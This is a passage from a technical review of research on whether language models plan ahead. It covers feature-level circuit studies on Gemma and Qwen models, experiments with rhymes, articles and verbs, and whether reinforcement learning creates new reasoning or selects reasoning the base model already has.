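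They take this as evidence that the model writes the comma because it is planning the "1". But closing the bracket finishes the function and leaves nowhere to put a "1". Anything that turned the comma into a closing bracket would therefore have removed the "1" too, even if it had nothing to do with a plan. In a case like this, one of the three changes causes the other two.

Keeping the comma in place while still suppressing the features would show whether the model still writes the "1". Suppressing randomly chosen features equally hard would show how often they meet the second criterion. Hanna and Ameisen ran a random-feature control, but Nainani and colleagues report none. The control matters because Nainani and colleagues subtract a fixed amount regardless of how active the feature was, which can push a hidden state well past the point where the feature is off.

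A third task gives the model a list of digits and asks for the largest number they can form, such as 321 from 1, 2 and 3. The chat model starts with `digits.sort()`. Features for "sort" are active at the tab that begins the line, before the model has written "digits". With those features suppressed, the model writes a loop that returns the largest single digit, 3 instead of 321. The code is still orderly, so the suppression didn't simply break the model.

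The researchers' rule about nonsense seems to have worked as intended elsewhere in the same task. When they suppressed features for a minus sign later in the program, again with α at 80, the model produced line after line of quotation marks, and they labelled that case "can't say".

### What the counts show

The tasks come from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python problems with tests. The chat model solved 120 of them when it always took its most probable token, and the researchers analysed the first 60. They could classify 24 of these, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no clear rule for which tasks involved planning, and the model sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next in the same program.

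The count of 13 planning tasks doesn't measure how often the model plans when it writes code. The search excludes any later token already in the prompt, including many things a programmer would plan to use, such as the function's inputs. Some of the 36 unclassified tasks may therefore involve planning too.

The base model then attempted the 24 classified tasks:

| Tasks | Solved by the chat model | Solved by the base model |
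|---|---|---|
| Planning (13) | 13 | 7 (54%) |
| Improvisation (11) | 11 | 11 (100%) |

All six of the base model's failures were on planning tasks. If the failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, this would have happened only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the planning tasks may just be harder, since a problem that needs a special formula or an unusual argument gives a model more ways to go wrong, whether or not it plans.

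The table also can't show that the chat model is the better planner. The chat model scores 100% because the researchers chose only tasks it had solved, which excluded any that only the base model could solve. A fairer comparison would also select tasks that the base model had solved.

The labels also describe how the chat model wrote its programs, and the base model may have solved some of the seven planning tasks by improvising. Nainani and colleagues considered this possibility and also ran their search on the base model. They report that it was still capable of planning "in many cases", but they don't say how many. The evidence that the base model plans is therefore mostly individual examples, the best of which is the tetrahedral-number function.

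### Does chat training refine planning or create it?

The largest-number task fits the paper's conclusion less well. The base model made the same mistake that the chat model made when "sort" was suppressed. It had features for "max" but showed no sign of the chat model's plan to sort the digits. Suppressing a competing plan couldn't help, because the base model had no better plan to replace it.

Nainani and colleagues could reply that the base model was still planning, but for the wrong word. That is reasonable if "create" refers to the general ability to plan, but it means that chat training can add new plans as well as choose between existing ones. Even the general ability is hard to establish from this example, because "max" begins the next thing the model writes, so promoting it may be just ordinary next-token prediction.

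A more serious problem is that Nainani and colleagues studied both versions using features from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model. They cite earlier work showing that such features usually transfer to chat models. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the same two versions of Gemma-2-2B with a tool trained on both at once, and found some features specific to the chat model. It also found that an older version of the tool had greatly exaggerated their number. If chat training created new planning features, autoencoders trained on the base model could easily miss them, so the method is biased towards the conclusion that chat training creates nothing new.

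This bias doesn't affect the evidence that the base model plans, since the features fit that model. So the study is stronger evidence that some planning comes from pretraining than that chat training adds none.

Later studies of other tasks mostly agree with Maar and colleagues' rhyme results that base models can plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 base models were slightly better than the chat models at choosing "a" or "an" before a noun, but much worse at choosing "is" or "are" before a number. They suggest the difference comes from the training data, because the second task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. This would fit the tetrahedral example, where the chat model's advantage was in choosing the right formula.

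Jacopin looked for features specific to code in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, using a different set of 2.5 million features. A search for programming terms returned 1,883 matches, all false positives. For example, the features that matched "for" also promoted translations of the English preposition, and those that matched "long" promoted the adjective in other languages. Jacopin thinks this is because code makes up only a small part of the model's training text. Nainani and colleagues, however, chose programming tasks because they believed code was well represented in that text.

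The two results are compatible, since "2" and "sort" are common outside code, and Jacopin says that the model may still plan code in ways this search can't detect. But the results make it harder to know what a feature for "2" represents. It may represent the factor (n + 2) that the model is about to need, or only the digit, which appears in many programs.

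## Planning by model size in the Qwen-3 family

Gemma-2-2B, the model that wrote those programs, has only about two billion weights, and planning may need more. To see how planning changes with model size, Hanna and Ameisen tested five chat models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. They also tested the 32B model, but couldn't trace its features because the transcoders they used only covered models up to 14B.

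### How to build a feature circuit

Their main tool is the feature circuit, which shows how features lead to a particular token, like the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The transcoders imitate the feed-forward networks. To build a circuit for one sentence, the researchers do the following:

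1. They replace each feed-forward network with its transcoder, which has 163,840 features. A transcoder is an imperfect copy, so they add its error on this sentence back in as a fixed correction. The output is then identical to the real model's.
2. They freeze the attention weights, and the factors the network uses to rescale its hidden states, at their values for this sentence. Each feature's input is then a simple weighted sum of earlier features.
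3. Starting from the output token, they compute how much each feature directly added to that token's score. They repeat this for the most influential features, working back to the words of the prompt.
4. They drop the features with little influence, read the texts that activate the others most strongly, and label and group them by hand.

Freezing the attention weights makes the contributions exact, but then a circuit can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Anything the transcoders miss ends up in the corrections, which nobody can interpret. A circuit therefore suggests which features matter, and the researchers check this by changing those features in the real model.

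### From "accountant" to "an"

The first task uses descriptions of jobs and objects. One prompt is "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence is an example of the format, included because without one the models often wrote something other than an article ("a" or "an").

In the 14B model's circuit for this prompt, features for "accountant" are active at the final "is". They activate features that promote "acc", the start of the noun. These activate features that promote "an", and the model writes "an".

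The "accountant" features don't seem specific to planning, since they represent the word wherever it comes up. This doesn't matter under Hanna and Ameisen's causal definition of planning, as long as the features cause both the noun and the article before it. A model can meet that definition even if, as a sceptic could say, it has only recognised what the sentence describes.

Of the 458 descriptions, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore report recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of "an" descriptions for which the model predicts "an". All the models had a recall of more than 80% for "a". The results for "an", and for "is" in a second task, were

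| Model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None, always "a" | Failed |
| 4B | Middling | Just below chance |
| 8B | Middling, but higher | Perfect |
| 14B | Over 80% | Perfect |

When the researchers supplied the right article, even the smallest models wrote the expected noun in more than 60% of cases, so an inability to produce the noun was not the smaller models' main problem.

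### Removing and boosting the planned word

To test the circuits, Hanna and Ameisen used a program to select planning features. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features' activations to zero where a model had predicted the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had predicted the wrong one.

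Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on descriptions that call for "a". This makes sense if a model defaults to "a" and needs the noun only to override that default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help, although setting random features to zero occasionally did some harm.

These experiments measured only the article, so they test backward planning. The evidence for forward planning comes from another experiment, in which the researchers boosted the same kind of features while the models continued children's stories. The models often then wrote the planned word.

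Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they already have the connections from noun to article but often don't activate the noun strongly enough. Counts of active planning features support this. On "an" descriptions, the 4B and 8B models had many such features active when they were right and far fewer when they were wrong. The two smallest models had few whether they were right or wrong, and the 14B model had many in both cases. The researchers call the mid-sized models' circuits nascent.

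The counts depend on how well each transcoder captures its model. Jacopin found that features for rhyme words had a stronger effect in Qwen3-0.6B than in Qwen3-1.7B, though both effects were tiny, and warns that differences in transcoder quality could distort comparisons between model sizes. This problem doesn't affect the recall figures, because measuring recall doesn't require transcoders.

### Is there a direct link from the noun to its article?

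The "accountant" features might raise the score for "an" by coincidence. Every feature adds a direction to the hidden state, and the direction for "accountant" might resemble the one that the network converts into a high score for "an". If something else in the model promoted both "a" and "an", this small increase would decide between them without any intermediate step.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze all the other features at their original values. The "accountant" features could still affect the output directly, but not through the features that promote "an". The effects were much weaker. Setting the planning features to zero did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. So most of the effect passes through the intermediate features.

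The children's stories also count against a direct link. Boosting a noun's features often made a model write the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it. This also counts somewhat against the planning account, because an active "accountant" feature isn't enough to make a model prepare the article. The rest of the circuit seems to depend on a sentence that calls for one.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word that spans several tokens. In that case, writing "an" would be no more a sign of planning than writing the first half of "accountant". The second task addresses this objection, because the single-word explanation is much less plausible there.

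### Small models that write "there are 1 dog"

A typical prompt in the second task is "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" or "are" and then the number of dogs left. Of the 36 ways to subtract a smaller number from a larger one using the numbers 1 to 9, only 8 leave 1, so "are" is usually correct. Every model wrote "are" when it was correct, but only the models with at least 8 billion weights reliably wrote "is" when the answer was 1.

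When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, right or wrong, even the smallest models wrote the correct number almost every time. A wrong verb gave sentences like "there are 1 dog". The smaller models could therefore do the arithmetic, but they didn't use the result to choose the verb one token earlier. This is a clear case of improvisation, and it shows that computing an answer and planning for it are different abilities.

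The 14B and 32B models made a different mistake. Given "is" when three dogs remained, they tended to write "1" so that the number agreed with the verb. Maar and colleagues' keys experiment on Gemma3 27B relied on the fact that adding "is" to the prompt never made the model write "1". The larger Qwen-3 models would probably have failed this check.

The circuits for this task contained features for the number, which activated features that promote the verb. The number features were most common when the answer was 1, 2 or 3. The model may lack such features for larger numbers, or the transcoders may have missed them. Setting the number features to zero made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. Freezing everything else again weakened the effects, but by less than in the article task. A direct link could therefore explain more of the effect in this task, although this task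 best addresses the objection about long words.

### Weaker results in Spanish and Chinese

Spanish nouns have a gender, which determines whether the article is "el" or "la". One of Hanna and Ameisen's 411 Spanish prompts describes a sea animal with eight tentacles, which should lead the model to write "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). The models usually got "el" right, but none always did. Recall of "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60%.

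Changing the planning features had little effect here, mainly because there were so few of them. Those the researchers found were often active on the English word for the noun. An English "octopus" feature doesn't carry a gender, so the model can't use it by itself to choose the Spanish article. The researchers suggest that Qwen-3 isn't good enough at Spanish, and that models with better Spanish might do more planning.

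In Chinese, which Qwen models handle well, a number needs a measure word before the noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Horses, cows and fish take different measure words. In a test with ten sentences, suppressing the noun features in one sentence and adding those from another made the largest model produce the other sentence's measure word in 52% of cases, compared with 20% for the smallest. Blocking the intermediate features left about half of the effect, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. This is encouraging evidence that planning for the next word isn't limited to English, though it comes from only ten sentences.

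### Couplets and the missing backward half

In all these tasks, the planned word comes only one or two tokens after the word that depends on it. To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. Qwen-3 32B wrote the first lines, which reduced the chance that the models would recall a famous poem. After "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath," the 8B model wrote "A shadowed path where no light dares tread", and the 14B model wrote "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death". The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting pairs like "craze" and "page", which share only a vowel.

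In the larger models' circuits, there is usually little sign of a rhyme at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line. This brings the features for that ending's sound into the second line, where they promote a rhyming word.

The researchers confirmed this by changing the near-end features. When they boosted these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they normally rhymed. So these models mostly look up the rhyme just before they need it.

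The rhyme features at the end of the first line could still have shaped the words in between. To test this, the researchers suppressed these features and added strongly boosted ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then ended on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme. The researchers count this as forward planning.

Ma and Rui found a similar trend in Qwen3 without using features. Patching at the last word of the first line switched the rhyme in 1% of couplets in the 0.6B model, 15% at 1.7B, 42% at 4B and 76% at 32B. Part of this increase must come from better rhyming, since patching can't switch the rhyme in a model that can't rhyme. Neither experiment shows whether the model had prepared anything before the last word.

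Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested whether the steered lines led up to their new rhymes. They removed the last word from each original and steered line, then had the model supply a last word while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original lines, but it succeeded about equally often after both. Steering did change the words in the middle of the line, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random sampling would. But these changes didn't seem to make the new rhyme fit better.

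### Why two tests of the same lines can disagree

Maar and colleagues' regeneration test supports the opposite conclusion. In all 23 models they tested, the words of a line made its own rhyme more likely than chance, and steered lines did about as well on the test as ordinary ones. Hanna and Ameisen also tested one of these models, the 8B Qwen3 chat model, so a difference in models can't fully explain the conflicting results.

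The main difference is the information available to the model when it produces the last word. Maar and colleagues remove both the first line and the steering, so if a model completes "And stood for years, enduring sun and" with "rain", the information that led to "rain" must have come from those words.

Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and leave the steering on. In the brick couplet, they would compare the steered "enduring sun and" with the original "enduring every", but a model steered towards "-ain" can easily finish the second version with "pain" or "strain". Both versions could then score the same, even if the model wrote "sun" because it planned to end on "rain". Their test can detect planning only if the new words make a rhyme more likely than steering alone does.

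In another test with the steering off, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases after a steered line and nearly 100% after an original line. The second figure means little, because the researchers used only couplets that had rhymed, and a model that always takes its most probable token will tend to write the same word again. The first line was also still in the context, so the models could get the original rhyme from it, regardless of which rhyme the steered line was leading to.

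Hanna and Ameisen's steering was probably weaker too. In most of Maar and colleagues' models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the old one had without steering. In most of Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines, the new rhyme didn't appear at all, so there is little reason to expect those lines to lead up to it. Their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them. Qwen-3 also tends to represent a sound like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, so it is easy to change only half of a rhyme.

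The prompts may also matter. Maar and colleagues let the models continue a text headed "A rhyming couplet:" and steered them between ten common rhyme sounds. They sampled 50 second lines for each first line, which can reveal small changes in probability. Hanna and Ameisen instructed the models to write only the next line and used only the most probable one. They took each new rhyme from a random couplet, so the rhymes were less uniform, and some may have been hard to fit to the subject.

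These differences make the negative result weaker than it first appears. But the regeneration test is also easy to pass, since the last few words of a line may be enough. The two results are compatible if models improvise most of a line and prepare only its final phrase. This fits Maar and colleagues' finding that the rhyme usually affected the words towards the end of the line. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines would help check this explanation.

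Hanna and Ameisen also found some evidence for such short plans. In a few of the 14B model's circuits, a feature promoting "night" was already active before the phrase "in the night". They boosted such features while models continued simple stories. In one story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting another feature produced "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the target word, stayed coherent and had earlier words that seemed to prepare for it. The researchers judged by hand whether the earlier words prepared for the target, and they remain quite uncertain about what these features do.

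Later tests on larger models, by Ma and Rui and by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also used rhymes. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. Neither team repeated the article and verb tasks, so it is still unknown whether the steady improvement up to 14B continues.

### Base and chat versions of Qwen-3

All the circuits came from chat models, but Hanna and Ameisen also ran the base models on the article and verb tasks. The base models did slightly better on articles because, from 1.7B upwards, they had higher recall on "an" than the chat models. So a model doesn't need chat training to choose an article that fits a noun it hasn't written yet.

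The chat models' much larger advantage on verbs came from "is". Both the base and chat models almost always got "are" right, but only the chat models eventually got "is" right most of the time. The base models had the number available, and wrote it correctly even after the wrong verb, but they didn't use it to choose the verb. The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers left out an instruction for the base models, but found that omitting it made little difference.

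If the researchers are right that this pattern comes from the training data, chat training can teach a model to plan in a particular kind of sentence without making it a better planner in general. But they compared only what the models wrote and didn't build circuits for the base models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a base model also reaches "an" through an "accountant" feature.

### Why planning might appear piecemeal

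Hanna and Ameisen think that planning, and backward planning in particular, is hard for a model to learn. The model has to represent the later word and also learn how that word constrains the words before it, which depends on the task. A model uses one set of features to choose the article that fits a noun and another to end a line on a rhyme, so learning to do one doesn't automatically teach it to do the other.

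On this view, a model first learns simpler ways to reduce its loss, such as writing "a" by default. It learns to plan only where planning would reduce the loss enough further, and a small model may not have the capacity to do so in every case. In the article task, a model that always assigns "a" a probability of 77%, matching how often it is correct, has an average loss of 0.54 nats on the article. Predicting the noun with certainty could remove all of that loss. Articles are far more common than couplets in English text, so a model would plausibly learn to plan for articles first. Larger models would plan in more situations, but through a growing collection of separate mechanisms rather than one general ability.

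The base and chat results fit this explanation. The base models mastered "an" before "is", while the chat models mastered "is" at 8B and "an" only at 14B. The chat models' order would be surprising if only the frequency of each pattern in ordinary text mattered. The order seems to depend on what each model was trained on, but this is the researchers' hypothesis, and they didn't vary the training data to test it.

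They also suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, an idea they take from Bachmann and Nagarajan. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it, and the model can then predict "accountant" without difficulty. This can be only part of the reason, because the model still incurs the loss on "an". Teacher forcing removes only the later problem of finding a noun that fits after the model has written "a".

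## What training on whole responses adds

Next-token training scores each token separately, but it still rewards some looking ahead, since the best guess about whether "an" comes next depends on the noun after it. Reinforcement learning scores the finished reply, so it also rewards the model for choosing early words that lead to a good ending. People often attribute planning in chat models to reinforcement learning because of this difference.

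### How a reward for the ending changes the first word

Suppose a model answers multiplication problems, and every reply starts with either "It's" or "First". After "It's", the model has to give the product straight away and is right 30% of the time. After "First", it writes out the steps and is right 90% of the time. In the training text, 80% of replies started with "It's", so the model starts that way 80% of the time too.

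Next-token training won't change this, because 80% is the correct probability for that text. Under teacher forcing, the loss on the product can improve the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't train the model to avoid "It's".

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole reply itself, and a program gives it 1 if the product is right and 0 if it's wrong. The average reward starts at

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

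GRPO, a common method, samples a group of replies to the same question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Training makes every token in above-average replies more likely and every token in below-average replies less likely. Replies starting with "First" score 0.9 − 0.42 = 0.48 above the average, and replies starting with "It's" score 0.12 below it. The model therefore shifts towards "First", even though people rarely wrote it, and its average reward rises towards 0.9. When a reply starts with "It's" and gets the product wrong, training makes "It's" less likely as well as the wrong number.

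Training on whole responses provides the feedback that habryka said pretraining lacks. It may still teach only a habit rather than planning, because a model can learn that writing "First" leads to higher reward, without representing any of the steps that follow.

Reinforcement learning also removes the penalty for settling on one continuation. A model that settled on 37 while predicting someone else's guessing game had a high loss. If the model plays the game itself and the reward depends only on giving consistent answers, it can pick 37 every time and receive the full reward.

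### Chat models that reuse the same phrases

If chat training makes models settle on fewer continuations, their replies to the same prompt should resemble each other. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting vs. Acting* by drawing 100 replies to each of 80 prompts from base and chat versions of Llama 2. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a chat model's replies to a prompt. About a quarter of the replies shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

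The researchers then lined up the replies with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. They looked for phrases of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same place in at least 20% of the replies. When they asked a chat model about the differences between Python and JavaScript, most replies contained the same long phrases in the same order, with different text in between. The base model's replies had no such shared sequence of phrases, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both models varied their wording about equally.

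Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and think they work as an implicit outline. They argue that planning is hard when chance decides much of what happens next, and that a model adds to that chance by sampling its tokens at random. A model can reduce this randomness by steering towards familiar phrases after which the continuation is nearly certain. When the chat models continued their own text, they gave the most likely token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Linear probes also predicted tokens up to three places beyond the next one more accurately for the chat model than for the base model.

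The model could be following an outline, but it could also be reusing set phrases. A model that always writes the same sentences is easy to predict, like the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. The study didn't change any hidden states to test whether a coming phrase affects the words before it. It also compared base models with finished chat models, so some of the repetition may come from instruction tuning on similar answers rather than from training that scores whole replies.

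The evidence that chat models lose accuracy at predicting text is more direct. They did worse than their base models on all nine collections of text tested, including conversations with chat assistants. They still did worse after further next-token training on the same kinds of text. They also ranked the possible continuations less well, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the gap. When guessing the last word of a passage, the 7B base model ranked an average of 7.6 wrong words above the right one, compared with 10.0 for the chat model.

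Li and colleagues suspect that this trade-off is fundamental, since a predictor has to keep the uncertainty in other people's text, while a model pursuing a goal does better by reducing the uncertainty in its own. This is still a hypothesis, and the models they tested are several generations old.

### Plans that settle as the reply grows

If next-token training rewards a model for anticipating whole texts, it's puzzling that probes usually find readable information about only the next few tokens. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that models do plan whole replies but often start with the wrong plan. Their account uses Bayes' rule:

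P(reply | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | reply) × P(reply)

The first factor on the right measures how well a reply would explain the prompt, and the second measures how common such replies are. Because people write prompts in a style slightly different from the model's own, the first factor distinguishes less clearly between replies. The second factor therefore has more influence, and the model starts towards a typical reply instead of the one the prompt calls for. As the model's own words fill the context, the first factor distinguishes between replies more clearly, and the plan shifts and then settles. A probe on an early hidden state would then predict late tokens poorly because the plan had changed.

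To test this, the researchers asked the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses, starting from different heights and always taking the most probable token. For each position, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted later guesses from the hidden state. As in earlier studies, its accuracy fell steeply the further ahead the guess was. But for guesses a fixed eight tokens ahead, accuracy rose at later positions in the list. By the end, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

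That is the predicted pattern, but repetition could also produce it. A model that always picks its most probable token often falls into a loop, where the current numbers are enough to predict the next ones. The models were told to make each guess independently, but they may not have done so. Steering one planned guess and checking whether only that guess changed would help distinguish between the two explanations.

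A second experiment measured the false first step itself. The researchers drew 64 numbers from a bell curve and had the model continue the list with 64 more. They then gave it only its own 64 numbers and asked it to continue again. They did this 100 times for each of seven bell curves. The average first number that Llama wrote was

| True mean | After numbers from the bell curve | After the model's own numbers |
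|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Llama's first number was closer to the true mean after its own numbers than after numbers it hadn't written in five of the seven cases, and further away in the other two. Qwen showed a similar tendency, but none of its seven differences was statistically significant. These results modestly support the idea that models start out biased when they read text they didn't write.

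The idea also reverses the usual worry about teacher forcing, which is that a model's own text will differ from the human text it was trained on. Li and colleagues' results suggest how both could be right. Their chat models were far more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing human text, but the difference was much smaller for their base models. False first steps may therefore come from post-training, but Yan and colleagues couldn't check this because they tested only chat models. They also acknowledge that lists of numbers may not behave like ordinary prose.

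### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or select it?

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models better at mathematics and programming. It's less clear whether it teaches them new ways to solve problems or makes them choose good ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

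1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of tries will usually fail a single try, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If reinforcement learning teaches new methods, the trained model should still outperform the original when both get hundreds of tries.

In most of their tests it wasn't. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems and then tested it on new ones. The percentages solved were

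| | One try | At least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single try but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. A similarly trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. The base model solved those 19 and four more.

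With enough tries a model can also guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such school-level problems. On an easier set called MATH500, the model trained for 150 steps was still slightly ahead at 256 tries, with 97.2% against 96.2%, so the researchers' conclusion that base models always catch up is a little too strong.

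Yue and colleagues did find that training on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, extended what a model could solve. The trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries. This training is ordinary next-token prediction on better text, and in their experiments it taught a model more new mathematics than rewarding the model's own reasoning did.

Later studies of mathematics mostly agree with them. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model failed 29 school-level problems before reinforcement learning and solved them afterwards, though the original model could also solve all 29 within 64 tries. But the paper also concludes that longer training can add modest new reasoning ability if the model has room to improve.

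In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, which already wrote long reasoning. Under a tight length limit, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished its answer. With a looser limit, most of the gain came from being right more often on problems that the starting model could already solve. Problems that only the trained model could solve, minus those that only the starting model could solve, added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the reasoning.

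### A few decisions in a long answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in an answer where training makes the difference. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, except where the two models' most probable tokens differed. There, the software inserted the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions. The percentages solved on one try were

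| How the answer was written | Solved |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same start, with the base model's own top token at each disagreement | 14.7 |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

Changing 4% of the tokens recovered 90% of the improvement, and changing only the first word recovered 35%. "Alright" has nothing to do with the mathematics, but the trained model begins long, careful answers with it, much like "First" in the multiplication example. The base model can evidently do most of the reasoning once a few tokens lead it to a good approach. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. Given 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

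The 4% figure understates the trained model's contribution. The model processed the whole answer so far at every step, and the decisions it changed may be the ones that require looking ahead. Similarly, a weak chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 will win more games, but giving that advice still requires a grandmaster's skill. Adding words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later changes, so the trained model did more than favor certain words. The experiment doesn't show whether its choices depended on a representation of later steps.

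### Problems the base model never solves

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a problem if every reply in the group is wrong, because each reward then equals the average. The same difficulty stopped models from learning star graphs with long arms, and easier problems may help here too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

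Tasks with several steps outside the model may also be different. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 tries at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. On mathematics without the tool, both solved 84.

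They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities when a task needs several dependent steps. The evidence is thin, because the trained model solved five new questions and no longer solved one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Their comparison with next-token training is stronger. A model trained on worked examples of the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the example-trained model missed, and missed one that the example-trained model solved. Practising on its own searches apparently helped the model more than copying correct ones, whereas Yue and colleagues found the opposite when a model copied a stronger model's reasoning.

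Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and that the main improvement was in how it combined the results. So even in their case for new abilities, much of what training did was select among existing strategies.

This dispute is about which problems a model can solve, so resolving it wouldn't show whether the model plans. A base model that finds the right approach once in 256 tries may have found it by chance. But the results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning creates the ability to reason from nothing. They are also consistent with the measurements of models' internals, which found signs of planning in both base and chat models.

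### Fixed computation and written plans

The objection that a model spends the same time on every token applies to both base and chat models. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in logic. Some of these questions take a computer far longer than others, and no program can settle all of them. A model that answers "yes" or "no" in one token takes the same time on each, so it can't be working through the hard ones properly.

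They think models instead do approximate retrieval, piecing together a plausible plan from similar ones in the training text. Their evidence came from Blocks World, a set of puzzles about restacking blocks. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in 2024, solved 356 of 600 puzzles, but it solved none when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names. The renamed puzzles were logically the same, and the change makes no difference to ordinary planning software. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, adds that people often mistake general knowledge about planning for a plan that would work. A model can describe how weddings are usually organised without being able to plan one that meets particular constraints.

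The usual reply is that a model can write out its reasoning. Each token it writes takes another pass through the network, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced. A model that writes 5,000 tokens before answering does about 5,000 times as much computation as one that answers in a single token, and it can write more for harder questions. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) gives this extra computation as one reason models trained to think in writing reason better.

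Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the reply and argued that asking for written steps, or training on them, changes the original task. That was reasonable when people had to supply the steps, but it's less convincing now that reinforcement learning gets models to write their own. The objection still holds in that a model can search only so much within a single pass. Extra computation also doesn't guarantee a correct plan, and Kambhampati considers that guarantee necessary for principled planning.

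### Planning benchmarks and long tasks

Written reasoning helps models on planning tests, but only up to a point. *LexiCon* (2025) gave models planning problems with added constraints, such as a condition that must hold at some point during the plan. Models that did not reason in writing usually failed when a problem had more than one constraint. With ten constraints, most models failed on the majority of problems, even though the test included models that do reason in writing, such as GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3.

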